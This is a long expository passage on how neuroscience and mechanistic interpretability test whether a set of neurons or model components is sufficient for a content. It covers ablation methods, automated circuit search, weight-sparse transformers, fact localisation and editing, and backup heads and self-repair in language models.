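A set of 200 neurons contains more than 10⁴⁰ different groups of 37. Dalgleish and colleagues tested only a few groups, but they chose the cells without regard to their preferred stimuli and used different groups on different days, so a great many other groups would probably have worked.

One explanation is that later areas respond to total activity. If a lick follows whenever about 37 extra neurons fire, any group of 37 is sufficient, just as any three units determine the output of a five-unit majority network. On this view, none of these groups is the representation. The threshold measures how much activity an experimenter has to add, and is weak evidence of how many neurons represent a natural touch.

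Pattern completion would explain the same fact differently. Many small groups could each activate the same larger ensemble, which would then be the vehicle. The small groups would trigger that ensemble without each carrying a copy of the content. The V1 results fit this explanation better, while the barrel cortex results fit the first explanation, at least within the volume that Dalgleish and colleagues could observe.

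Both explanations require a threshold. This is useful because neurons fire spontaneously, so an animal that reacted whenever any one cell fired would constantly perceive things that were not there. In a model by Marshel and colleagues, a population of N excitatory and inhibitory neurons stays quiet on its own, but stimulating on the order of √N of them activates on the order of N. In a population of 400, stimulating roughly 20 cells would be enough.

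### Activity that a readout ignores

Stimulation shows what a few cells can do, but not how redundant the brain's own activity is. Measuring that redundancy requires knowing which differences in activity matter to whatever receives the signal, and researchers usually do not know this for a brain. Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Constraints on neural redundancy* by defining the receiver themselves. Three rhesus monkeys moved a cursor on a screen by changing the activity of about 90 recorded units in their motor cortex, and the researchers chose the formula that turned this activity into cursor movement.

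In a simplified case with two neurons, the cursor's speed might be the sum of their firing rates, r₁ + r₂. Rates of 10 and 30 then have the same effect as rates of 20 and 20, and Hennig and colleagues call the two patterns redundant. The sum is output-potent, because changing it changes the cursor's speed, and the difference r₁ − r₂ is output-null. In the experiment, they used ten dimensions, two output-potent and eight output-null, to describe the main shared variation among the units.

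If output-null activity has no effect on the cursor, the brain might save energy by keeping it low, or let it vary freely. Hennig and colleagues tested predictions from these and other ideas against the recordings, scoring error from 0 percent for a perfect match to 100 percent for a complete mismatch. Each monkey used two formulas in turn, and the predictions for one formula used activity recorded under the other.

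| Assumption about output-null activity | Average error |
|---|---|
| As few spikes as possible | 73.2% |
| Any value within the possible range, equally likely | 56.6% |
| As close as possible to a fixed baseline | 30.9% |
| Same overall spread as before, whatever the movement | 23.8% |
| Old pattern for the intended movement, corrected where the cursor needs it | 17.4% |
| Tied to output-potent activity in the same way as before | 13.4% |

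The last assumption gave the smallest error in 41 of 42 sessions. Because the data were limited, even a perfect hypothesis would have had an error of about 7 percent. Output-null activity thus does not vary freely but is coupled to output-potent activity.

This coupling produces something close to an unread copy. The output-null activity varied with the cursor's direction, so it carried information about direction even though it had no effect on the cursor. Other parts of the brain may have used it for something else. The coupling also limits which combinations of activity occur. Many patterns that would move the cursor in the same way are possible in theory but rare in the monkey, so a test of sufficiency over every combination includes cases the brain seldom produces.

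### Redundancy and degeneracy

So far "redundancy" has meant that several parts carry the same content. Biologists often use the word more narrowly. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in living systems, reserves it for identical components with identical functions, such as the many pacemaker cells that generate the heartbeat. Degeneracy means that different components have partly overlapping functions. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally collected examples of it from across biology in a 2001 review. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates the difference with a boat, which has redundancy if it has two engines and degeneracy if it has sails and oars.

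*Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes Eve Marder's work on the circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crustaceans. Two simulated circuits with quite different connections and ion channels (the pores that carry electric current into and out of cells) produced the same rhythm, and recordings showed that real animals with different circuits also share it. The minimal sufficient system in one animal may therefore differ from the one in another.

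The distinction affects Chalmers's reply to the problem of redundancy, which was that anything able to break the correlation between two groups of cells would reveal the true correlate. *Networked buffering* points out that degenerate components behave differently in some conditions. A boat's sails fail in a calm but its oars do not, so a wide enough range of weather can separate the two. Two identical engines on the same fuel respond alike to all weather, so finding out which one is driving the boat requires tampering with one of them.

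The stimulation experiments probably involve both kinds of redundancy. Two groups of vertical-preferring cells in the same layer of V1 seem nearly interchangeable, since the mice succeeded immediately with new groups. Groups in layer 5 and in layers 2 and 3 are less alike, though either can lead a mouse to the right choice. Stimulating a group in layers 2 and 3 selectively recruits cells both there and in layer 5, whereas stimulating a group in layer 5 does so only within layer 5.

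## Testing sufficiency in an artificial network

In the mouse experiments, the results depended on the ongoing activity of the neurons that were not stimulated. In an artificial network, researchers can set every activation in every run, so they can test directly whether a set of parts is sufficient for a content. In a preservation test, they let the set work normally, disturb everything else and check whether the behaviour stays the same. In a production test, they use activation patching to copy the set's activations from a run with the content into a run without it, and check whether the content's effects appear. Stimulating neurons in a mouse is also a production test, but the activity is artificial rather than copied from another occasion.

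### Preservation and production

Suppose that five attention heads in one layer of a language model each output 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 if it is singular. The model adds up the five values and continues with "are" if the total is at least 1, and with "is" otherwise. Any one head can therefore make the model produce "are".

For a production test, we run the model on "The manager", where all five heads output 0, and replace some of these outputs with those from "The managers". Replacing one output raises the total to 1, which makes the model choose "are", so one head is sufficient to produce the effects of "the subject is plural". One head is not sufficient for "the subject is singular", because a model running on "The managers" keeps choosing "are" until we replace all five outputs with zeros.

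A preservation test might require the right verb for both prompts when we keep some heads and give the others their outputs from the opposite prompt. On "The managers", keeping one head is enough. On "The manager", any head we replace outputs 1 and makes the model choose "are", so we have to keep all five. The smallest sufficient set therefore has five heads in the preservation test, compared with one in the production test for plural subjects.

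For a given pair of prompts, both tests here create the same mixture, with the set's outputs taken from one prompt and the remaining outputs from the other. The sets differ in size because the production test covered only one content, while the preservation test covered every answer the model must give.

When the parts are in several layers, the two tests can disagree even about a single content. Suppose that the five heads get the subject's number from one earlier head. If we insert that head's activation from "The managers" into a run on "The manager", the five later heads respond to it and the model chooses "are". The earlier head therefore passes the production test by itself. It fails a preservation test, because there we also disturb the five later heads, and the information goes no further. A set has to include a complete route from the input to the output to pass a preservation test,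 but not to pass a production test.

Researchers often call replacing a normal activation with a corrupted one "noising" and the reverse "denoising". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes noising a component as a test of whether it is necessary and denoising it as a test of whether it is sufficient. A preservation test, however, uses noising to test whether a set of components is sufficient, because it noises everything outside the set.

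### What to put in place of the other activations

Chalmers left open exactly which disturbances conditions C should allow. Anyone who runs a preservation test has to decide, because the ablated parts must have some value. In the example with five heads, and with half the prompts plural, the choice changes the answer:

| Output of the ablated heads | Heads needed to get both verbs right |
|---|---|
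| zero | one |
| their average over all prompts, 0.5 | four |
| their output on the opposite prompt | five |

Zero ablation assumes that an activation of 0 carries no information. In this example, 0 is the signal for a singular subject, so setting four heads to zero makes them all indicate "singular", and the remaining head has to correct them only when the subject is plural. In other networks, a part may never output 0 in normal use, so setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Of the three methods, zero ablation is the most like a lesion, and Chalmers excluded lesions.

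Mean ablation removes the differences between inputs but keeps a part's typical level of activity. It assumes that the average is neutral for the network, but in the example the average is 0.5, which no head ever outputs. With three heads kept, the outputs of the two ablated heads add up to 1, and the model predicts "are" for every subject. The choice of inputs to average over also matters. If all of them call for a verb next, the average still carries that information, and a search will not find which parts supply it.

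Resampling ablation replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input. The network produces each of these values on some input, but the combination may never occur. The method also assumes that the two inputs differ in every feature whose processing we want to locate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give an example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where a model has to work out whether a variable in computer code holds a set or a string. If both prompts use the same variable name, exchanging activations between them doesn't disturb the parts that copy the name, so the resulting circuit omits those parts.

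Certified patching uses a verification program to prove that the patched network's output stays close to the original network's for every activation the ablated parts could have while the input varies within some region. The researcher has to choose the region, and verification is so far practical only for fairly small networks.

Whatever the method, researchers need a measure of success. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses two. The first is faithfulness, on a scale whose zero is the performance that remains when every part is ablated:

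faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the whole network − score with everything ablated)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network. To test completeness, researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest. If the circuit is complete, performance should fall about as far as if they had ablated everything. When components are redundant, a circuit can be faithful without being complete. With zero ablation, any one of our five heads is a perfectly faithful circuit. But ablating that head leaves four others, and the model still gets every verb right, so the circuit is as incomplete as possible. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would not detect the other four heads.

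### An automated search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the preservation test into a search called ACDC. The researcher supplies prompts that show a behaviour, similar prompts that do not, a description of the model as a graph, and a threshold τ. In the graph, the nodes are heads and MLPs, and an edge connects two nodes if the output of one feeds into the other. The search then works backwards from the output:

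1. Take an edge and replace what passes along it with the activation from a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions now are from those of the intact model.
3. If the distance has grown by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge, keeping all earlier removals in place.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the intact model's probability for each possible next word and Q is the reduced model's. Suppose the intact model gives "she" 90 percent and "he" 10 percent, τ is 0.05, and removing one edge changes the probabilities to 80 and 20. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.037, which is less than τ, so the edge is left out. If removing the next edge makes the probabilities 70 and 30, the divergence rises by a further 0.080, to 0.116. That increase is more than τ, so the edge is kept.

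The threshold limits the damage from each removal, not the total. A hundred removals that each add 0.04 would all pass but together produce a divergence of 4. In one of Conmy and colleagues' tests, a small model had to fill in the right variable name in the documentation of a Python function. With τ at 0.005, the search kept 258 of 1,377 edges. With τ at 0.095, it kept 34, and on average the reduced model scored a wrong name above the right one. The size of a "sufficient" circuit depends heavily on how much loss the researcher will accept.

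The search can recover much of what researchers had found by hand. The language model GPT-2 Small tends to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for this task, and all 68 were among those researchers had already identified.

Chris Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 Small continues sentences such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" with "she". The corrupted prompts began with "That person". In the circuit, early components process the name, and two heads in the middle layers then move information about the person's gender to the word "is", an unexpected location because the word has no gender. An MLP processes the information there, and two later heads carry it to the end of the sentence. Mathwin and colleagues checked that these heads attend to the expected words when nothing is ablated.

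Conmy and colleagues tested whether search methods find circuits where none exist by shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained network. The shuffled network no longer showed the behaviour, so a good method should have failed to find a circuit for it. ACDC did better on this test than two rival methods, which could partly reproduce the behaviour from the shuffled network, especially with zero ablation.

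No single type of ablation worked best on every task. For tiny transformers that other researchers had built to carry out a known algorithm, ACDC recovered the circuit exactly with zero ablation but did poorly with corrupted activations. For the documentation task, corrupted activations worked better. In one comparison at the same threshold, they gave a circuit with 98 edges and a divergence of 0.67, while zero ablation gave one with 177 edges and a divergence of 3.35.

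ACDC also misses copies. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which an MLP calculates 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) from the outputs x and y of two heads. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, so this is an any-of-two version of our example. They ran ACDC, using zero ablation, on a prompt for which both heads output 1. It removed the first head's edge and kept the second's. As in the majority network, which one it kept depended on the search order. Conmy and colleagues note that this is easy to fix in a toy model, but that it is less clear what would help in a real one.

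A circuit's measured sufficiency also depends on which edges the test keeps. ACDC selects individual edges, but many studies then keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two procedures on circuits that ACDC had found in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence. After seeing A B C D, the model should complete a later A B C with D. Keeping all outgoing edges raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit tested this way can therefore look sufficient because of edges that ACDC had excluded.

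### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues changed the network rather than the method of searching it. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero for much of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes a model less likely to spread a content over more neurons than it needs.

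They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers and looked for the smallest circuit for each. Every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to a residual channel) had an adjustable number that determined whether it was kept. A training procedure adjusted these numbers together to keep both the task error and the number of nodes low. Deleted nodes were fixed at their average activation over the general training data. The procedure aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. When sparse and dense models performed equally well on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in the dense models.

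One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. If the content is "the text opened with a double quotation mark", then within this circuit the vehicle is first a single neuron and then the channels that pass its signal on.

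Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. When they ablated only the circuit's nodes, performance on the tasks collapsed. In these cases, the rest of the network could not fully take over the circuit's function.

Sparse training did not remove all redundancy. In another task, the model counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets. Two successive attention layers write almost the same value to the same residual channel. When Gao and colleagues replaced the second layer's contribution with a rescaled copy of the first's, the model's general loss rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set that contribution to zero. They therefore dropped the second layer from the circuit and strengthened the first to compensate. They warn that merging nodes this way can hide real differences between them, and they did it only where the two signals matched closely.

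The researchers also used the counting circuit to predict errors in the whole model. Because the circuit takes an average, a long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model did make mistakes on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than faithfulness alone, because the search had not selected the circuit for its behaviour on such inputs.

Sparsity seems to make a network easier to interpret only if it is present during training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from an already trained vision transformer divided the remaining weights into more separate groups, but the circuits for recognising each class of image were no smaller. In models that were sparse from the start, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights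 can be interpreted individually, unlike in dense models. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability.

A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the main experiments and described the results in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but several checks suggested that the pruning can construct a circuit instead of finding one. The clearest check used a nonsense version of a pronoun task in which the model should continue with "she" after a phrase such as "when Rita" and a verb. The researcher used the pruning to look for a circuit that continues with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. It produced one with about 30 nodes and more than 95 percent accuracy, although the model had never learned any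 such rule. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

Part of the explanation is that the model rescales activations to a standard size before the output. If many nodes each add a little support for the right word, a pruned model with only a few of them has smaller activations. The rescaling then enlarges those activations, so a few nodes have the effect of many. When the researcher held the rescaling at its values from the intact model, the circuits became much larger. A small set may therefore pass a preservation test because the network's own arithmetic compensates for the missing parts.

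Another check used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", where the right continuation is "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender and ignoring the first. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, while many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none. The pruning prompts were too limited to separate "the first person is male" from "the second person is female".

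These results come from zero ablation, which the researcher chose because it gave smaller circuits. The researcher concedes that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have taken about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had already accepted that their own circuits fall short of a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can be set to any value it takes on ordinary data. Their early attempts to meet this standard were much harder than mean ablation. They argue that an unnatural average will usually make a circuit look worse, not better. But the nonsense task shows that a search can still exploit ablations if it tries enough combinations. A commenter on the replication recommends ablating randomly chosen groups of nodes, or letting an adversary choose the groups, so that the pruning cannot rely on one combination.

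### Checking every case in a region

Hadad and colleagues take this idea further by covering every input in a region. They join the network to a copy of the proposed circuit that receives the same input, then use a verification program to check whether any input in the region can make the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. If the program proves that none can, the circuit is faithful for the whole region and not just for a sample of inputs.

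They ran two versions of the same greedy search on four image-recognition networks. One version removed a part if the remaining circuit still agreed with the network on sampled inputs. The other removed it only if the program certified agreement over a small region around those inputs. Both used zero ablation. They measured how many of the finished circuits were faithful throughout the region.

| Images | Faithful throughout, sampled search | Faithful throughout, certified search | Average size, sampled and certified |
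|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 and 6.8 |

Sizes are counted in neurons for the digits and in filters for the others. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern across an image. The certified search's 100 percent is guaranteed, because it never accepts a removal that breaks the condition. The low figures for the sampled search and the small difference in size are more informative. On the digits, circuits that never failed on nearby inputs had about three more neurons on average than circuits that usually failed on at least one. A search that aims only for the smallest circuit will tend to leave out such neurons, because they make no difference on the sampled inputs.

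A second experiment varied the activations outside the circuit instead of the input. These could take any values that the network produces as its input moves through the region. For digits, 58.0 percent of the circuits found with zero ablation stayed faithful, as did 55.7 percent of those found with mean ablation. The certified circuits were smaller here, averaging 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation. For the photographs, 46.4 percent of the zero-ablation circuits and 33.3 percent of the mean-ablation circuits stayed faithful. Passing a test with one fixed replacement value is therefore weak evidence that the parts outside the circuit do not matter.

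Certification is slow. For the digits, the input experiment took about 610 seconds per circuit with certification and 0.3 seconds without it. Certification also covered only small neighbourhoods of particular images, so a certified circuit may still fail on a different kind of image. Hadad and colleagues say that current verification programs cannot handle the most advanced models.

### Where a model stores a fact

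Causal tracing, the method behind the Eiffel Tower example, is the best-known attempt to locate a content with a production test. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, also ran it on "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted the run by adding random noise to the input representation of the subject's name, then repeated the corrupted run with one clean activation restored, at one layer and one token.

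The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the whole state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's output at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

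Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. To test this, they changed the weights of one such layer. They treated the layer's output matrix W as a memory that maps a key vector k, representing the Space Needle, to a value vector v, representing facts about it. Their method, ROME, makes the smallest suitable change to W so that it maps k to a chosen value, for example one that leads the model to answer "Paris". On a standard set of 10,000 test cases, 99.8 percent of such edits produced the intended answer.

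In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the traced location of a fact predicted where an edit to that fact would work. They used 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew and measured how far an edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that editing methods normally change. At layer 6, the usual place for edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

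One reply is that tracing and editing are different interventions, since tracing restores an activation in a damaged run, while editing installs a false answer in the weights of an undamaged model. Hase and colleagues tested this reply by making editing more like tracing. They corrupted the subject and trained the edit to restore the true answer. Tracing then predicted editing success to some extent, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

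Another reply is that there was little variation in edit success to predict. Edits reached an average score above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so the large share of the variation that the choice of layer explained may mostly reflect failures there. We would expect success at so many layers if a network can receive the same content at many points. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Given that conjecture, a successful edit at layer 6 is compatible with their general picture, but it does not show that the fact was stored there before the edit.

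Wang and Veitch (2025) later made the same point with attention heads in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They studied a model with 1,024 heads and a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 heads that distinguished true answers from false ones, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads. Wang and Veitch found that this simple edit worked much better at the selected heads than at 16 random ones, which seems to confirm that the probes had found the right heads.

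Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as retraining the output weights of all the heads, but editing random heads often worked just as well. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, 5 were as effective, and none of the 5 had stood out in the probing. An optimised edit can write information into the residual stream that the head never carried, and later layers will still use it. A production test that inserts only the head's own activations from another run is more restrictive, since it can transfer only information the head carried. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model scores given answers instead of writing its own.

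## Backup components and self-repair

Ablation results are easy to interpret only if the rest of the network keeps behaving as it did before, and in language models it often does not. When researchers ablate one component, later components change their output, sometimes enough to make up for most of the loss. A component that contributed a lot to the model's output can then look dispensable, and one that contributed almost nothing can become important because of the ablation. The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small.

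### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model continues texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before it converts scores into probabilities. The average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

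Working backwards from the output, they found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. The main route has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps later heads from attending to "John".
3. Three name movers attend to the remaining name and raise its score.

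Two more groups, previous-token heads and induction heads, give the model another way to detect the repetition. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the penalty for confident mistakes.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any copies. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now raised the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these heads and called them backup name movers. Even before the ablation, four of the eight attended to names and copied them much as ordinary name movers do. After the ablation, one of the two negative name movers lowered the right name's score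 less than before, and the other began to raise it.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated. C∖K is C without the components in K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** for every set K of components in C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small. The circuit and the whole model should respond alike to the same damage.
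- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Removing v must matter at least once some others have gone.

Completeness is meant to detect backup components. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either works. Let F be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| Criterion | C₁ alone | C₁ and C₂ together |
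|---|---|---|
| Faithful | yes | yes |
| Complete | no | yes |
| Minimal, as Wang and colleagues define it | yes | yes |
| Minimal, as Chalmers defines it | yes | no |

C₁ fails the completeness test when K is the whole of C₁, because removing K leaves nothing of the circuit while the model still has C₂. Completeness therefore requires including C₂ as well, but C₁ and C₂ together are not minimal in Chalmers's sense, since each is sufficient alone. Wang and colleagues avoid this conflict by using a weaker notion of minimality, under which a part of C₁ counts as needed because removing it breaks the behaviour once C₂ is gone.

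If the test is monotonic and can only pass or fail, completeness and this weaker minimality together pick out a single set, the union of all the minimal sufficient sets. Suppose a circuit omits part of a minimal sufficient set S, and let K be everything in the circuit outside S. The model without K still contains all of S and works, but the circuit without K contains only part of S and fails, so the circuit is not complete. Conversely, if removing a component v breaks some sufficient set, that set has a minimal sufficient subset containing v. This union is much like the one in Chalmers's reworded definition.

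The union of minimal sufficient systems includes backups as well as copies in constant use. The behaviour survives if we ablate either the main component or its backup and keep the other, because ablating the main component activates the backup. We can't tell from a preservation test alone which of the two was working in the intact model.

The 26-head circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the whole model's, so it achieved 87 percent of the model's performance. A smaller circuit without the backups and negative name movers came within 0.1, making it better by faithfulness alone. But it did worse on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads.

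Even the full circuit failed the hardest completeness test. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many for Wang and colleagues to try, but a greedy search for the worst ones found a gap of 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original score. On the minimality test, removing any one head changed the score by at least 1 percent of the model's original score for some choice of K.

### The Hydra effect

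Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, using prompts that asked for facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

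They measured the importance of a layer in two ways. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the predicted word. Its total effect is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect on most prompts and in most layers, although it should usually be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information.

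When McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the predicted word, lowered it less after the ablation. Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

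Self-repair can occur without a backup component taking over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one component adds x to a word's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x, even though no other component supplies the same content.

### Repair in ordinary text

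Rushing and Nanda measured repair for single heads on ordinary text instead of a special task. They define it as

self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair appeared in many later heads, in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes an ablation raised the correct word's score.

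Some of this repair came from the rescaling before the output, the same step that helped small pruned circuits pass preservation tests in weight-sparse transformers. If S is the size of the residual stream in the intact model and S′ is its size after the ablation, which is usually smaller,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2 percent difference in size offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they regard the figure as a rough guide. Rescaling also partly offset the loss of heads in the last layer, which have no later components to compensate for them.

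Individual neurons also contributed to self-repair. In Llama-7B, at least one neuron in the last MLP layer offset a tenth or more of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. Such neurons had often been counteracting the head and did so less after the ablation. The neurons that compensated most varied from word to word. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 percent of the words examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

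### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons per model that carried more than half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. Instead of simply deleting this core, they varied its signal by degrees. A dose λ of 1 leaves the core as it was, 0 sets it halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite version. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

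contribution = own + γλ

Here γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core, and "own" is what it contributes when the core carries no signal. Of the 81 later units examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those, so they contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

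Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation releases an opposition that was already active. But a negative slope is compatible with two quite different units:

| Unit | own | γ | Normal run (λ = 1) | No signal (λ = 0) | Opposite signal (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pure opponent | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| dormant backup | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Once the core's signal has gone, the backup can support the right answer by itself, but the opponent contributes nothing. So whether a unit is a second vehicle for the content depends on "own" as well as the slope. Ahmad and colleagues chose units linked to words for truth and falsity, so the high proportion with negative slopes may not hold for other units or tasks.

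Their scale shows why deletion can mislead. If a core neuron has an activation of 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false version, the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to 0 for the true statement gives a dose of −3, three times the dose of −1 that the false version gives. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports a related problem in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27 percent, but giving them their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons' activations were nearly constant across questions, so the drop from zeroing them did not show that they carried any particular answer.

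Layers also oppose each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, some layers partly reversed what the previous layer had added. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the output sometimes made the next layer add something in the missing direction. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backups in the indirect-object circuit.

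### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided repair into its sources for the indirect-object task. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and used the identity

H = D − R − B − N

where H is the loss at the output and D is the direct contribution removed. R is the release of heads that normally suppress the predicted name, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, with ten heads ablated, total repair was 0.97, of which 0.32 came from release and 0.51 from the other components.

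They then compared models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data. In one test they also held selected responding heads at their normal outputs to stop them from compensating. The figures below are logit differences, and a negative loss means that the model did better after the ablation.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss, free to respond | Loss, backups held | Loss, backups and suppressors held |
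|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model fully compensated for the loss, but mostly because its suppressing heads suppressed less. This could compensate for less in the largest model, where those heads normally lowered the logit difference by only about 5 percent of its total, compared with 25 percent in the smallest. The backups still helped in the largest model, since holding them fixed raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88.

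The positive response was also spread across more heads in the larger model. One head accounted for at least 90 percent of it in the model with a billion parameters, while it took 34 heads in the 12-billion-parameter model. A complete list of backups may therefore be harder to compile for a large model, even though the model repairs less of the damage.

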